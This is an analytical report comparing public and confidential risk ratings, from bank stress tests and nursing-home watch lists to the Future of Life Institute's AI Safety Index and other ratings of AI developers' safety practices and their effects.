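Governments rarely explain this secrecy, but some motives are easy to guess. A foreign ministry that publicly called a partner likely to massacre its own citizens might lose the access it needs to prevent the massacre. Its assessment may also rest on informants or intercepted messages that publication could expose. Officials may also want to avoid blame for ignoring a warning. In his memo, Woocher wanted a public system partly as an independent check on such government analysis. Because the lists are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether private atrocity warnings work better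 than public ones.

### How the European Systemic Risk Board decides

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the European Union's whole financial system, decides separately whether to publish each warning, as *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) requires. The board addresses its warnings to governments, supervisors and EU bodies, not to banks.

A simple majority of the board's members present can issue a warning. The warning goes to its addressees and, in confidence, to the European Parliament, the Council of member governments, the European Commission and the EU's financial supervisors. Before voting to publish it, the board must inform the Council early enough for governments to react. Publication requires at least two-thirds of the votes cast. The board must also tell the addressees before publication, and they have the right to publish a reply.

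The board has 37 voting seats, 27 of them for the heads of national central banks. If everyone votes, 19 members can issue a warning but 25 are needed to publish it, so 13 can keep it secret. Many voters come from countries that might receive a warning themselves, which gives them a reason to be cautious about publication. Even so, in November 2016 the board published warnings to eight countries, including Sweden and the Netherlands, about their housing markets.

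The ESRB can also recommend specific action by a two-thirds vote. Recipients, which can include governments, must then report what they have done or justify doing nothing. Both rules apply even if the recommendation stays secret.

### The economics of publishing stress tests

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. In the worst scenario of the Federal Reserve's 2013 test of 18 large banking companies, the American economy shrank by nearly 5%, unemployment rose to 12% and share prices fell by more than half. A bank whose capital would drop below a set minimum was expected to raise more capital or pay its shareholders less. Unlike CAMELS ratings, the results are public by law.

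*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) reviews the economic theory. Investors who see the results charge risky banks more for funding, and banks that expect this have a reason to take fewer risks. Publication also makes it harder for supervisors to hide bad news about a bank they would prefer to spare.

But publication can set off a run. Each depositor knows that all the others have seen the published result, so depositors may give it more weight than it deserves and ignore their own information about the bank. If investors see a bank's income but cannot tell what kind of loans produced it, managers may also make loans that pay quickly so that the bank looks stronger, even if other loans would be worth more over time. And if traders rely on the official results instead of doing their own research, supervisors can learn less from market prices.

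Publication can also stop institutions from insuring one another, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose five banks each need assets worth at least 100 to avoid a damaging loss. Their assets are worth 130, 120, 110, 90 and 80, but nobody knows which bank has which. If they agree to share their gains and losses, each ends up with the average, 106, and all five are safe. If a supervisor publishes the figures first, the three strong banks have no reason to share, and the two weak ones suffer the loss.

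In a crisis, publishing some information may help. Suppose the five banks are worth 120, 110, 90, 80 and 50. Their average is 90, so sharing among all five would not save them. But the first four average 100, which is enough. In a model by Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner, which Goldstein and Sapra describe, the best policy is to announce which banks belong to that group without giving their individual values. The four can then insure one another, and only the fifth is left exposed. Full publication or complete secrecy would save only the two strongest, because sharing would never start. The policy works less well if strong banks know how strong they are, since they must then be persuaded to join the weaker ones.

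*Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015) uses another model to examine banks' candour with their supervisor. A supervisor that keeps results confidential can get banks to tell the truth, but only by treating them leniently when they admit to problems. Lenders expect this leniency and charge banks more because of it. A supervisor that publishes has to spend more on monitoring and demands more capital than necessary. In this model, publishing is better when the supervisor's own estimates are relatively inaccurate. This counts against the view that only precise ratings should be public, although the result may not hold outside banking.

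Models like these show that harm is possible, but not that it is large. Goldstein and Sapra still favour publishing stress test results, because they think it makes the financial system more stable even if it distorts decisions at individual banks. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, they would limit the distortion by keeping the Federal Reserve's test models secret, so that banks cannot prepare for them, and publishing each bank's risks in detail.

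### What happened when the results came out

The Federal Reserve first published stress-test results by bank in May 2009, during a financial crisis. Hennessey (2009), in *Should bank stress test results be public*, reported that regulators gave the banks their results privately on 24 April and planned to publish some of them ten days later. Hennessey, a former White House economic adviser, leaned towards publication, seeing a small chance that it would cause a panic and a much larger chance that it would make markets better informed.

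The results covered 19 banks and found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital between them. No run followed. In 2014 Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino found that investors had largely guessed beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Share prices fell more at banks whose gaps were larger than expected. The results therefore gave investors new information without causing the disaster that opponents of publication feared.

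Goldstein and Sapra suggest that the 2009 US bank stress test succeeded largely because supervisors had said in advance what a bank needed to pass and what would happen if it failed. The US Treasury had also promised to supply capital that banks could not raise elsewhere, so a depositor who read that a bank was short of capital also knew it would get some. Few organizations that publish risk rankings can promise such support to those they rank.

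European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks in July 2010, and only seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but their losses helped force the country to seek an international rescue four months later. Goldstein and Sapra write that the test was widely thought to lack credibility. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the next European test, in July 2011, and needed a rescue that October. The main harm in Europe was therefore false reassurance, which supervisors could have reduced with a tougher test but not by naming fewer banks.

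After later American tests, Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner looked for signs that the official results had displaced private research, as some feared, and reported in 2017 that they had found none.

In June 2020, the Federal Reserve decided to publish only the banks' combined results for its coronavirus scenarios. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti, in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, called the plan self-defeating, arguing that disclosure is the main point of a stress test and that withholding results risks instability. No banking panic followed, and the Federal Reserve resumed publishing results by bank in December. But the episode is a weak test of their argument, because the Federal Reserve had also limited banks' payments to shareholders and was supporting markets on a huge scale.

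### The secret list of nursing homes

The US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs a programme of extra inspections and penalties for the country's worst nursing homes. The programme has 88 places, and states fill vacancies from a CMS list of 440 candidates, according to the health department inspector general's report *CMS’s Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes* (HHS OIG, 2025). CMS published the names of the homes in the programme but not the candidates. A family could therefore choose a home without knowing that officials considered it among the worst in its state.

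In 2019 Senators Bob Casey, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, asked CMS to release the candidates' names. CMS declined, and in June the senators published the April list of about 400 homes. Within days CMS agreed to publish the list every month, according to the Senate Aging Committee's *Casey, Toomey Secure CMS Commitment to Publicly Release Monthly List*.

Families choosing a nursing home need to know which ones inspectors worry about. They need this even if, as CMS's chief medical officer said in the agency's defense, nursing homes already face more oversight than any other kind of care (Skilled Nursing News, *CMS ‘Just Getting Started’ on Nursing Home Oversight Amid ‘Secret’ List Controversy*, 2019).

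InsuranceNewsNet's *Senate report reveals nearly 400 troubled nursing homes* quotes a trade association official who objected that inspections were only one measure, and that people should also look at staffing and patients' health. The senators' report described a Texas home where sewage had seeped into the kitchen floor. Its owner said it had bought the home in February and had since fixed every problem. If so, the new owner was suffering for the previous owner's failures. A list updated monthly can at least drop such a home sooner than one updated annually.

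CMS was still publishing the list in September 2025, judging by a link in the Long Term Care Community Coalition's *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2025). It is not clear whether naming the candidates has improved their care. Homes in the programme, whose names were already public, often relapsed. Of the 495 that improved enough to leave between 2013 and 2022, 318 (64%) had another serious violation within three years. The inspector general found that homes with more staff were more likely to keep their improvements. Publicity does not give a home money to hire nurses. But homes in the programme also received extra inspections and fines, so their relapses do not show the effect of publicity alone.

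Researchers could compare homes that barely made the candidate list with homes that barely missed it, before and after the names came out in June 2019. The pandemic makes this harder, because CMS suspended most routine inspections nine months later, in March 2020.

### The British plan to name more firms under investigation

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) normally names a firm under investigation only in exceptional circumstances. In February 2024 it proposed to do so whenever it judged this to be in the public interest. According to Finance Magnates' *FCA to abandon public interest test under name and shame plans*, it hoped that publicity would deter misconduct elsewhere and encourage witnesses and whistleblowers to come forward. Johnson's study of American workplaces gives the deterrence argument some support, since it found that publicity about one employer's violations improved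 safety at others nearby. But OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, announced penalties after inspectors had found violations, whereas the FCA would have named firms before it knew whether they had done anything wrong.

This was also the critics' main objection. An investigation is more like a risk forecast than a conduct grade, since it means only that the regulator has grounds for suspicion. Customers may leave anyway, and they may not return if the firm is later publicly cleared. Zawya's *UK regulator's softened name and shame plan unconvincing, lawmakers say* reported that lawmakers, lawyers and industry groups also called the plan harmful to London's competitiveness. Some opponents had an obvious interest in less scrutiny, but that does not weaken the point about innocent firms.

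The FCA softened the plan in November 2024. FCA's *Greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2024) made the likely effect on the firm a central part of the decision. Firms would also get ten days' notice instead of one business day, according to the law firm CMS's *Regulator retreat*. The changes did not satisfy the industry. In February 2025 a House of Lords committee concluded that the FCA had not made a convincing case, according to UK Parliament's *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way* (2025). On 12 March the FCA dropped the proposal, citing "the lack of consensus" in a letter quoted by Insurance Times (2025).

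The FCA kept part of the plan. For investigations that began on or after 3 June 2025, it can confirm a case that another official body has already announced. It will also publish more detail about what it is investigating without naming the firms, according to HSF Kramer's *Listing regime FCA approach to enforcement*. Other firms can then check themselves for the same problem, but customers can't tell from this detail whether their own firm is under investigation.

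### Ways to publish part of a ranking

A rater can take a middle course between full publication and secrecy by telling the named actors their grades before publishing them. This gives the actors time to correct factual errors and prepare a remedy, and means they don't learn their grades from a journalist. But the grades can leak, and insiders can profit from them before publication. Hennessey doubted that American regulators could keep the 2009 results quiet for even ten days. A longer notice period also gives actors more time to lobby the rater or threaten to sue. A rater can limit this pressure by accepting only corrections of fact and publishing a list of the changes it made.

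Broad bands let the rater avoid claims about tiny differences. In Goldstein and Leitner's model, they even save banks that would be ruined if exact figures were published, but they do so by hiding which banks are weak. A depositor in the example above would not know whether a bank in the better group was worth 120 or 80. An actor also has little reason to improve unless it is close to the edge of a band.

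Delay makes a run less likely because old news is a poor guide to an actor's present condition. Since 2010 American law has required the Federal Reserve to name the banks that borrow from its discount window, but only about two years after each loan. Depositors therefore can't use the names as they used the bank lists of 1932, but they also can't use them to protect themselves. A two-year delay would make an atrocity forecast that covers two years useless as a warning, although outsiders could still check its accuracy.

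Anonymous or combined results can reveal a widespread problem without blaming anyone. The IMF, for example, publishes its vulnerability findings for low-income countries by region and other groupings. But anonymity can spread suspicion. If a supervisor announces that one of ten similar banks is close to failure without naming it, cautious depositors at all ten have a reason to leave, whereas naming it would have endangered only that bank. The nine sound banks may then each declare that they are not the one, as Brookings suggests would happen with large problem banks, and their statements will identify the tenth.

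### Why a private warning may achieve little

The main objection to secrecy is that the people who receive a private warning can ignore it with few consequences, because no voters or reporters will ask what they did about it. When Robinson interviewed officials about the IMF's early warnings, very few could name a policy that the exercise had directly influenced. One central bank governor had asked staff to follow up on a risk, and one finance minister had used an idea in a speech. IMF staff believed the meetings had changed some participants' thinking, which is possible but hard to verify.

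Secrecy also kept the warnings from people who might have acted on them. Many officials told Robinson that their ministers had passed on little of what they heard, and countries that shared a seat did not always brief one another. Senior officials in one major country did not know that the IMF's board received a briefing before each meeting. Robinson recommended that the IMF circulate the results more widely and consider telling the public more.

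Public warnings do not guarantee action either, as those about the Rohingya show, but campaigners and opposition politicians can quote them. Where nobody inside the country or company can do so, a private warning may be almost as effective and is less likely to provoke defiance.

Outsiders also cannot check a secret rating. Goldsmith and Butcher could test the Atrocity Forecasting Project's list against later events because it was public. Nobody outside government can test an intelligence agency's list this way, and the analysts who compiled it may remember their successes better than their false alarms. Many national officials told Robinson that the IMF's models were a "black box", and this opacity made them less inclined to follow the IMF's advice.

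A rater can answer part of this objection without naming anyone in advance. If it has the legal power, it can require a written reply to each warning, as the ESRB does with its recommendations. It can let an independent evaluator see the ratings, or leave each forecast with an outsider and publish it when the forecast period ends. Others could then check its record, including the cases it got wrong. This still wouldn't help a depositor, a nursing-home resident or a threatened minority who needed the warning at the time.

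## How AI developers are rated in public and what has followed

The organisations that rate AI developers publish a score for each company but, unlike bank supervisors, have no power to inspect or punish anyone. The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. The trafficking tiers also rely on reputational pressure, but they have the backing of the American government, which the institute lacks.

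### How the AI Safety Index is made

The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. Five are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three are Chinese (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek), and Mistral is French. The institute chose them mainly by their models' rankings on Arena, the leaderboard on which some companies had privately tested many variants. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

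Staff at the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking; testing by outsiders before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks; serious incidents; military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's policy identifies, measures and limits extreme risks |
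| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents; positions on AI laws |

A safety framework is a company's published policy on extreme risks. It sets out which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if a model turns out to be too dangerous.

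The staff used company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions about matters that companies seldom disclose, such as their internal rules on whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute set absolute standards for the grades but did not say how much each indicator should count, so two experts who agreed on the facts could give different grades.

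The institute converted the letter grades to numbers on the American university scale, where an A is 4, a C is 2, an F is 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

### The grades of July 2026

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
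|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
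| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

These grades come from the institute's table. The institute's text differs from the table in two places. It gives OpenAI a C+ overall and lists C- as the best grade for existential safety. The table is more likely to be right about OpenAI, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3.

A gap that small means little. If five experts graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its domain average would have risen by 0.2 and its overall score by 0.03, enough for a C+. xAI would have avoided an F if its grade in a single domain had been one step higher. The institute emphasized that one American, one Chinese and one European company had failed, but the American one failed by 0.05 points. The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, is meaningless. The gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta is much more reliable.

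The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, which may help the experts grade candidly, as confidentiality seems to have helped the IMF's staff. But outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much the experts disagreed or put a margin of error on the scores.

Existential safety was the weakest domain. The three leaders did better there than the other six companies mainly because they had published more research and supported outside researchers. The experts did not think any of them had a credible plan for controlling the systems it was trying to build. They also found that no company had run human uplift trials on its flagship model. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, such as making a weapon.

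### Limits of the evidence

The institute acknowledges a significant limitation, which is that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. Companies also decide what to disclose, so a bad grade may reflect secrecy instead of carelessness. A company that spent heavily on protecting its models from theft, but told nobody, would get no credit for it.

The grades for current harms depend partly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One of the experts said passing them showed only basic functionality. The institute agrees that benchmarks and recorded incidents probably understate the harm, because many harms, such as the effect of chatbots on education, are hard to measure or to trace to one company.

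Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute itself: whether the company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute had recruited signatories for that statement, according to Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. A company could be open and careful and still oppose a ban. These two indicators can't have moved the overall grades much, but they reward companies for cooperating with the rater and joining its campaign.

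Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also points out that several of the experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are prominent critics of the race to build advanced AI. If they are stricter than other experts, all the grades may be too low, though strictness alone would be less likely to change the order of the companies.

### SaferAI's rating of safety frameworks

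SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risks, rates only one of the institute's six domains but examines it in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the greatest risk it is willing to accept.

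Scores for each criterion range from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, if it could hardly be better. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers combined the criteria into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The other seven scored between 8% and 18%, and the median was 18%. These scores look very low partly because the researchers compared a young industry with others that have managed deadly risks for decades. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing framework on every criterion. Companies could thus improve a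 great deal by adopting promises that a competitor has already made.

Stelling and colleagues published a score, quotations and their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. A company that disagrees can find the exact sentence it disputes, which it cannot do with the institute's averaged letter grades. But SaferAI had a conflict of interest, because it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The good score may simply show that the advice was good. The World Bank had a similar conflict when it charged governments for advice on reform while ranking them.

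A company may also fail to follow its framework. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety evaluations, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. The method scores only the framework's text, so it cannot penalise this. It also does not measure whether a promised process is any good, so a company can score well for setting a danger threshold that is far too high.

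### Why raters disagree about Meta

Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also gave Google DeepMind 20%, but gave Meta 21%.

| Rating | Main evidence | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Text of the safety framework | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | Wider safety practices, including research | 5% | 20% |
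| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 37 indicators in six domains | D+ | C |

The raters disagree mostly because they count different things. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index give credit for safety research and model cards, which gives Google DeepMind an advantage over Meta. That advantage disappears if only the companies' safety frameworks count. In its framework, Meta explains in more detail how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and makes more specific promises about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind relies more on phrases that leave it free to do nothing.

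Even SaferAI's own figures are weak evidence that Meta has the better framework. Meta scored higher for analysing risks (27% against 21%) and for governance (15% against 12%), but Google DeepMind scored higher for treating risks (27% against 20%). A slightly different weighting would have reversed their order. The raters who gave Google DeepMind its two scores of 20% were measuring different things on different scales, so the matching scores are not evidence that they agreed.

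Ratings can also depend on who does the scoring. The Future of Life Institute graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own experts assign the scores. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, so changes in the texts may explain part of the difference from SaferAI's ratings.

The institute also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research when grading existential safety. The ratings are therefore not fully independent, so agreement between two of them does not amount to two separate confirmations.

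In a fourth rating, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises the companies had made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in the companies' own publications. OpenAI came first with 83%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. Eleven companies got zero for protecting their models from theft, but they had never promised to publish their security measures, and some may have had good reason not to.

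All these ratings, except perhaps AI Lab Watch's, put Anthropic or OpenAI first. This could be because the two companies are the most careful, or because they write the most about safety, since the ratings all rely heavily on what companies publish.

A rater can avoid this problem by testing the models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index, launched on 1 December 2026, that combines five tests of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One checks whether models still refuse when someone uses common tricks to get around their refusals. A company can't improve its results by writing a better policy, but the tests don't cover most of what the other raters examine, such as whether anyone has the authority to stop a dangerous release.

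### How transparency scores rose and then fell

Researchers at Stanford and other universities first published the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. It measures how much companies disclose about their models, from the training data to the number of users, and each of its 100 indicators is worth one point. Because it doesn't measure safety, a company that openly described a dangerous model would score well.

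| Edition | Companies | Average score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that a rating has changed what AI developers do. The researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked each company to write a report on its own practices. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies set up internal procedures to prepare these reports and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The companies wrote the reports for this index, so it must have caused at least some of the disclosures, although this account comes from the rater, not the companies.

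Some of the new information was useful, such as how much computing power companies had used to train their models. Companies lost nothing by disclosing other information. For example, several gained points by explaining that they did not use human workers to create training data. The two averages also covered different sets of companies, so not all of the 21-point rise reflects greater openness.

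The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. The researchers rewrote the indicators, often asking for more specific information, and scored xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. Six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not provide a report that the researchers could score, whereas all 14 had done so the year before. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, probably in part because they knew where to find the information.

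But companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used in training in 2024, but not in 2025. Scores fell by 37 points at Mistral, 29 at Meta and 14 at OpenAI, but by only 2 to 6 points at Amazon, Anthropic and Google. Stricter indicators alone would not easily explain why the falls differed so much. Much of whatever the 2024 edition achieved seems to have been temporary.

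IBM got 95 points in 2025, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14. The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, a ranking can get the worst performers to improve without giving anyone a reason to lead. But the five may also have similar scores because they have similar secrets to protect. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for this kind of information even without a ranking.

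### What companies did after the first AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index, one in late 2024, two in 2025 and one in July 2026. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies had shown almost no interest in the survey at first, and that more than half of them later taking part "shows that they care".

The most recent figures are less encouraging. Kulp reported that five of eight companies answered the survey in December 2025, including every American company except Meta. In July 2026, five of nine answered. Meta was among them, but xAI, which had taken part in earlier editions, did not answer, and neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. Answering a survey is also a weak sign of concern about safety, since it takes little effort and counts towards the grade.

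Companies have published more policies since 2024. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had safety frameworks, and most had added detail to them. The other four companies had none. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the first edition of the index came out. Meta and xAI published theirs after that edition, in early 2025, but they had already promised to do so at a May 2024 summit of governments and companies in Seoul.

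Whistleblowing policies are a better test of the institute's influence, because its survey asks about them in detail. Tegmark told Kulp that companies had improved, and gave Google's greater openness about its policy as an example. Seven months later the institute still counted only Anthropic and OpenAI as having published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had given details in the survey or published related documents. The experts also found that a good policy did not guarantee good treatment. Meta's scored reasonably well, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

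Overall grades improved in the first year and then mostly stalled or fell. In the 2024 edition Anthropic led with a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a D+, and Meta had an F. By December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each had a C+, Google DeepMind had a C, and Meta had a D. In July 2026 Meta's grade rose again, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. The grades of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud stayed the same.

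Some of these changes may be tiny. If the boundaries between grades were the same in both editions, OpenAI may have lost only a few hundredths of a point. Meta needed at most a modest improvement to reach a D+, and it rose from sixth place to fourth partly because Z.ai and xAI dropped below it. xAI and DeepSeek fell further, by at least 0.35 and 0.53 points respectively.

In July 2026 the institute also changed the test by adding indicators for serious incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. Meta's survey answers gave the experts more information about the company than before. The experts also noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle, which may have had nothing to do with its grades.

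### How leading companies weakened their promises to pause

In the first safety frameworks, companies promised to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not make it safe enough. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises while it was grading them.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its framework, dropping its promise to pause on its own if necessary and making a pause depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar ones. One expert on the institute's panel thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks throughout the industry. If each company may relax its commitments when another does, one careless company can allow all the others to relax theirs.

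Anthropic did at least explain its decision at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with xAI, which replaced its February 2025 draft framework in August. In the draft, xAI had promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but in the final version it says only that it may give them fuller versions of its publications. It also removed specific limits on its models' abilities. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's limits on hacking. SaferAI lowered xAI's scores on several criteria as a result.

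Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place in the AI Safety Index after it dropped the promise that would matter most in an emergency. Such a result is likely because the overall score is an average of six domains. If a company's grade for safety frameworks fell by one whole letter, for example from B to C, its overall score would fall by only 0.17, which is less than the width of one grade. Anthropic could have lost two whole letters there and still had a C+.

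Public grades were evidently not enough to make four of the leading companies keep a burdensome promise. The ratings may still have had some effect, since without them companies might have dropped their promises sooner or with less explanation. Journalists also noticed the retreat, and Axios put it in its headline, ahead of the question of who had come first.

### What companies say about their grades

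Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models. Anyone can download such a model and change it, so Mistral argued that its customers can build in the safeguards they need. It also called it dangerous to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

Mistral has a point about some indicators. One of them measures whether a developer prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once people have the model on their own computers. But a developer of open models can publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and answer a survey, and Mistral had done none of these to the institute's satisfaction. DeepSeek and Alibaba also release open models, and both scored higher. A company that releases open models can also disclose little about itself, and Mistral was among the three lowest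 scorers in the 2025 Transparency Index.

Mistral's reply resembles the defiance of governments that reject a bad grade as biased, but a single statement to a journalist does not show that the grade made Mistral more attached to its practices.

The raters make the strongest claims of success. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. This is plausible, because an employee who wants a whistleblowing policy can point to the survey's question about it and ask how the company will answer, much as workers in unionised factories could use press releases about safety violations. But Tegmark did not give an example that outsiders could check, and no company seems to have said publicly that it changed a safety practice because of a rating.

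### Other explanations for the changes

New laws are the most obvious alternative explanation for the longer safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. In December 2025, shortly before the Californian law took effect, Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", whose name strongly suggests that it was written to meet legal requirements.

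The same law may have encouraged companies to promise less. If breaking a promise can bring a fine, a lawyer will advise the company to write "may" instead of "will". This is only a possibility, and OpenAI had loosened its framework before California passed the law. But if the law did have this effect, a rater could see frameworks become longer and weaker at the same time and wrongly attribute both changes to its own grades.

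In the 2025 Transparency Index, companies that had signed the EU's code scored slightly higher than those that had not. The code may have made signatories more open, or open companies may have been more willing to sign. The AI Safety Index also counts signing the code as an indicator, so a signature raises a company's grade even if the company changes nothing else.

Ratings may also influence developers by shaping laws. Wan and colleagues write that EU lawmakers and the sponsors of a bill in the US Congress drew on the first Transparency Index when they wrote transparency requirements. If so, some of the apparent effect of such laws began with a rating. However, the researchers are describing their own influence, and the lawmakers had other sources.

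The effect of press coverage of ratings is harder to separate from that of other news about AI. The Future of Life Institute lists reports on its index in *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and many other outlets. In July 2026 the news agency AFP reported that Anthropic had come first and that the industry as a whole was failing (*Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, Digital Journal, 2026). Ratings depend partly on such coverage, since few customers or employees will read a report of more than a hundred pages. But journalists also reported on lawsuits over suicides, cyberattacks and the military use of AI. A company that improved its safeguards after one of those stories might have done so without being rated.

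None of these studies isolates the effect of a rating on an AI developer's conduct. The Transparency Index can show that companies wrote reports for it, but not that they made their models safer. Wang and colleagues likewise cannot show that companies' promises to the White House changed their conduct, and ask companies to disclose what they did differently because of them. The usual methods for isolating an effect are of little help because raters cover only about a dozen companies, which face many of the same laws and news stories, and there is no similar group of unrated companies to compare them with.

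The closest thing to a test is whether companies adopt practices that raise their grade but that the new laws do not seem to require. One is publishing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives its model. Another is publishing a description of how the model should behave. Both take little effort, and both already counted in the AI Safety Index of December 2025. In July 2026 Anthropic was the only company that published both. OpenAI published a description of its models' behaviour and xAI published some of its system prompts, but the other six companies published neither. Some of them may worry that competitors or hackers could use the information. Still, the prospect of a slightly better grade apparently did not persuade most companies to take even this small step.

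## What the evidence implies for safety ratings of AI developers

Most AI developers have not taken even easy steps to improve their safety grades, which suggests that the grades matter little to them so far. If so, the side effects are probably small, since a company has no reason to game a grade it ignores. That could change quickly if governments or large customers began to rely on the ratings. The experience of states, banks, hospitals and carmakers suggests what might happen then, but each side effect depends on conditions that may not hold for AI developers.

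### Raising a grade by disclosing more

Gaming is likely when an actor wants a better score and can get one more easily than by reducing risk. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index already offers an easier way, since one of its six equally weighted domains, information sharing, mostly rewards openness. Meta has a D+ (1.3) there and Anthropic has a B+ (3.3). If Meta caught up with Anthropic and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise by

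(3.3 − 1.3) / 6 ≈ 0.33

Meta would still have an F for existential safety. It would need a C in that category to gain the same 0.33 points, and no company has scored above a D+.

The extra points would raise Meta's score from 1.32 to 1.65, which is still a D+ because a C- starts at 1.7. xAI would benefit more, because a B+ for information sharing would lift its overall grade from an F to at least a D-, even if it kept building and testing its models exactly as before.

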